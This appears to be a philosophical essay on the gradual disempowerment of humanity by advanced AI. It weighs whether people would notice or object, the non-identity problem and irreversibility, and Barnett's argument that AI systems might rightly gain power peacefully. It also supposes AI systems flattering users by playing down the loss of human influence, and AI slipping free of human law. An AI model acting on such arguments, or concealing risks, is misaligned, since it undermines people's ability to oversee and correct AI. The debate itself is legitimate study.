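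The campaigns for women's suffrage are a better reason to doubt the premise that people don't want influence they have never had. Most of the women who campaigned had never been able to vote, and neither had their mothers. But they could see that men had the vote. In a society where no human had much influence, people would have no such group to compare themselves with, and would have to learn from history that things had once been different. The premise is therefore more plausible if everyone loses influence than if only some people do.

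Davidson thinks generations may replace each other more slowly in a world with advanced AI, because he expects people to live much longer. Culture often changes radically because older people die. A commenter replies that older people usually lose influence long before they die, as they stop working and drift away from the institutions that shape culture. People who remember when elections mattered might still be alive at 150, but their memories would influence the culture only if younger people were interested in them.

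### What votes and purchases can reveal

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* points out that people's choices are not independent evidence of their welfare if an AI system helped to create the wants behind them. Suppose a news app gradually makes its readers less interested in politics. When its owners see readers skipping political stories, they offer fewer of them. The data would suggest that the app was serving its readers' tastes, although it had helped to produce them.

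People can still express opposition by voting, as they did over data centres in November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of 41 local ballot measures in 10 US states to restrict data centre construction, and a report that only one town voted in favour of data centres. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger about utility bills, water and pollution.

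People see a higher electricity bill every month, but they get no such regular notice when they lose influence. The votes therefore show mainly that people resist AI development when it harms them in ways they can see. Some voters did care about influence. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists local control among voters' concerns. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), a Texas organiser describes rural voters' anger that the officials closing their schools for lack of money were giving billions to data centres. A better test of the masking argument would be a town where a data centre cut everyone's bills but took decisions away from residents.

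Voters also don't have to discover a loss of influence by themselves, because opposition parties, rival companies, journalists and researchers all have something to gain by exposing it. Davidson adds that truthful AI systems could warn people, and that a gradual process would leave time to study the problem and respond.

Davidson also gives the best reply to his own objection. People might prefer AI systems that play down the loss, and companies might stop offering franker systems that make the companies look bad. The remaining critics would have good evidence, but others would take their warnings as attacks. The user studies give this scenario some support, since people rated flattering answers more highly. Davidson finds the scenario coherent but unlikely on a large scale, partly because AI systems will have to be truthful wherever people can check them, and this honesty may carry over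 to other subjects.

He thinks power would more likely end up with the few people who own or control advanced AI. Those people would know what they had gained, so not everyone in the society would overlook the loss. They would also have a motive to keep everyone else content, so other people's indifference might be a manufactured preference.

The feedback premise is the weakest of the four as long as critics can speak and elections can remove a government. But critics can only tell people about a loss, not make them mind it. A society that understood the warnings and didn't care would know it had lost its influence, and the remaining disagreement would be about whether that was bad.

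### If later generations approve

Suppose in 2150 AI systems make all the important decisions. People live long and comfortable lives, they know how their society works, and after open discussion nearly all of them approve of it. Their great-grandparents, who lost their influence in the 2050s and objected strongly, had a clear complaint because they valued that influence and had not agreed to give it up. It is less clear whether anyone alive in 2150 has a complaint.

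If only welfare matters, a later generation that is content without influence probably hasn't been harmed by losing it. Terlazzo's view that a preference can be bad for an earlier self but good for a later one doesn't help here, because the earlier and later generations are different people. Most of those alive in 2150 would never have been born if history had gone differently, so they can't say that they would have been better off under another arrangement. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Kulveit and colleagues still think that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential even if it never lowered anyone's quality of life, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends. Their argument is about what humanity could have achieved, and doesn't identify anyone who is worse off.

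Their welfare may also be less secure than it looks. Duvenaud expects the comfortable period to end when land or energy becomes scarce again. Whoever controls the rest of the economy might then consider it decadent to give a few humans an acre of land that could support millions of digital minds. People with no influence would have no way to resist. This danger gives the people of 2150 a reason to object before they have come to any harm.

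On Berlin's and Pettit's accounts of freedom, people don't become free by approving of their loss of influence. They still lack options, or live at the mercy of systems they can't control. These accounts explain what people lack better than who wronged them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody has to plan gradual disempowerment, since it can result from companies, states and individuals each following their own incentives. The best candidates for blame are people who could see the risk in time and had the power to reduce it.

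The third answer is that the people of 2150 can't change their minds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control over its future as the collective capacity to set and reset its goals. By that standard, people can lose control even if the arrangement serves every goal they now have.

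Irreversibility isn't always bad. Eradicating smallpox was supposed to be permanent, and no later generation has reason to complain. But an arrangement of power affects whether people can correct mistakes, including the mistake of accepting it. If people born in 2200 object to an irreversible arrangement that people in 2150 accepted, they can't undo it, and their predecessors' approval doesn't justify it to them. This seems to me the strongest objection, because it doesn't require saying that the contented people of 2150 are wrong about their own lives.

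### Whether a peaceful decline could be good

Some people think humans should not try to keep their power indefinitely. Commenting on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Matthew Barnett compares humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence during the Industrial Revolution. Most people don't regret that loss. Individual aristocrats were not necessarily worse off, and many other people gained. AI systems may likewise have interests that matter morally, and people could prosper by trading with them. Barnett also compares AI systems to children, who should be free to grow up and pursue their own goals if they do so peacefully and lawfully.

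Ian Turner asks what people could offer in trade if machines did almost everything better. Barnett answers that they could live off their property, as retired people do, and that the law could protect them. Any individual today is far weaker than the rest of society combined, but rarely fears being attacked by it. Turner doubts that human laws could bind superintelligent AI systems, any more than chimpanzees could have used laws to keep humans out of their forests. He adds that if AI systems earned higher returns than people, they would eventually own all the capital. In the earlier example, people were 130 times richer after a century but had only 8% of the capital, which fits both Barnett's optimism about wealth and Turner's worry about power.

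Davidson makes a related case that doesn't depend on AI systems having interests of their own. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, so if AI systems reliably served human interests, refusing to hand over decisions could be a serious mistake. This is a good argument for delegating, but people would need to be able to tell whether the systems still served them and to take the decisions back if they didn't.

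Duvenaud would let existing humans decide whether to create a future full of digital minds. If they keep control and conclude that it would be wonderful, they can create it. Wiblin objects that this makes human approval too important. A future that no human endorsed might still be good if some things are valuable whatever people think, or if AI systems are conscious and get what they want. Duvenaud replies that a good outcome would be an unlikely accident if humans lost control.

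Barnett's view and Duvenaud's are less opposed than they seem. If AI systems have interests that matter, people could recognise this and choose to share power with them, as legislatures have extended the vote to new groups. Gradual disempowerment could lead to a similar distribution of power without anyone asking whether the AI systems could benefit from it.
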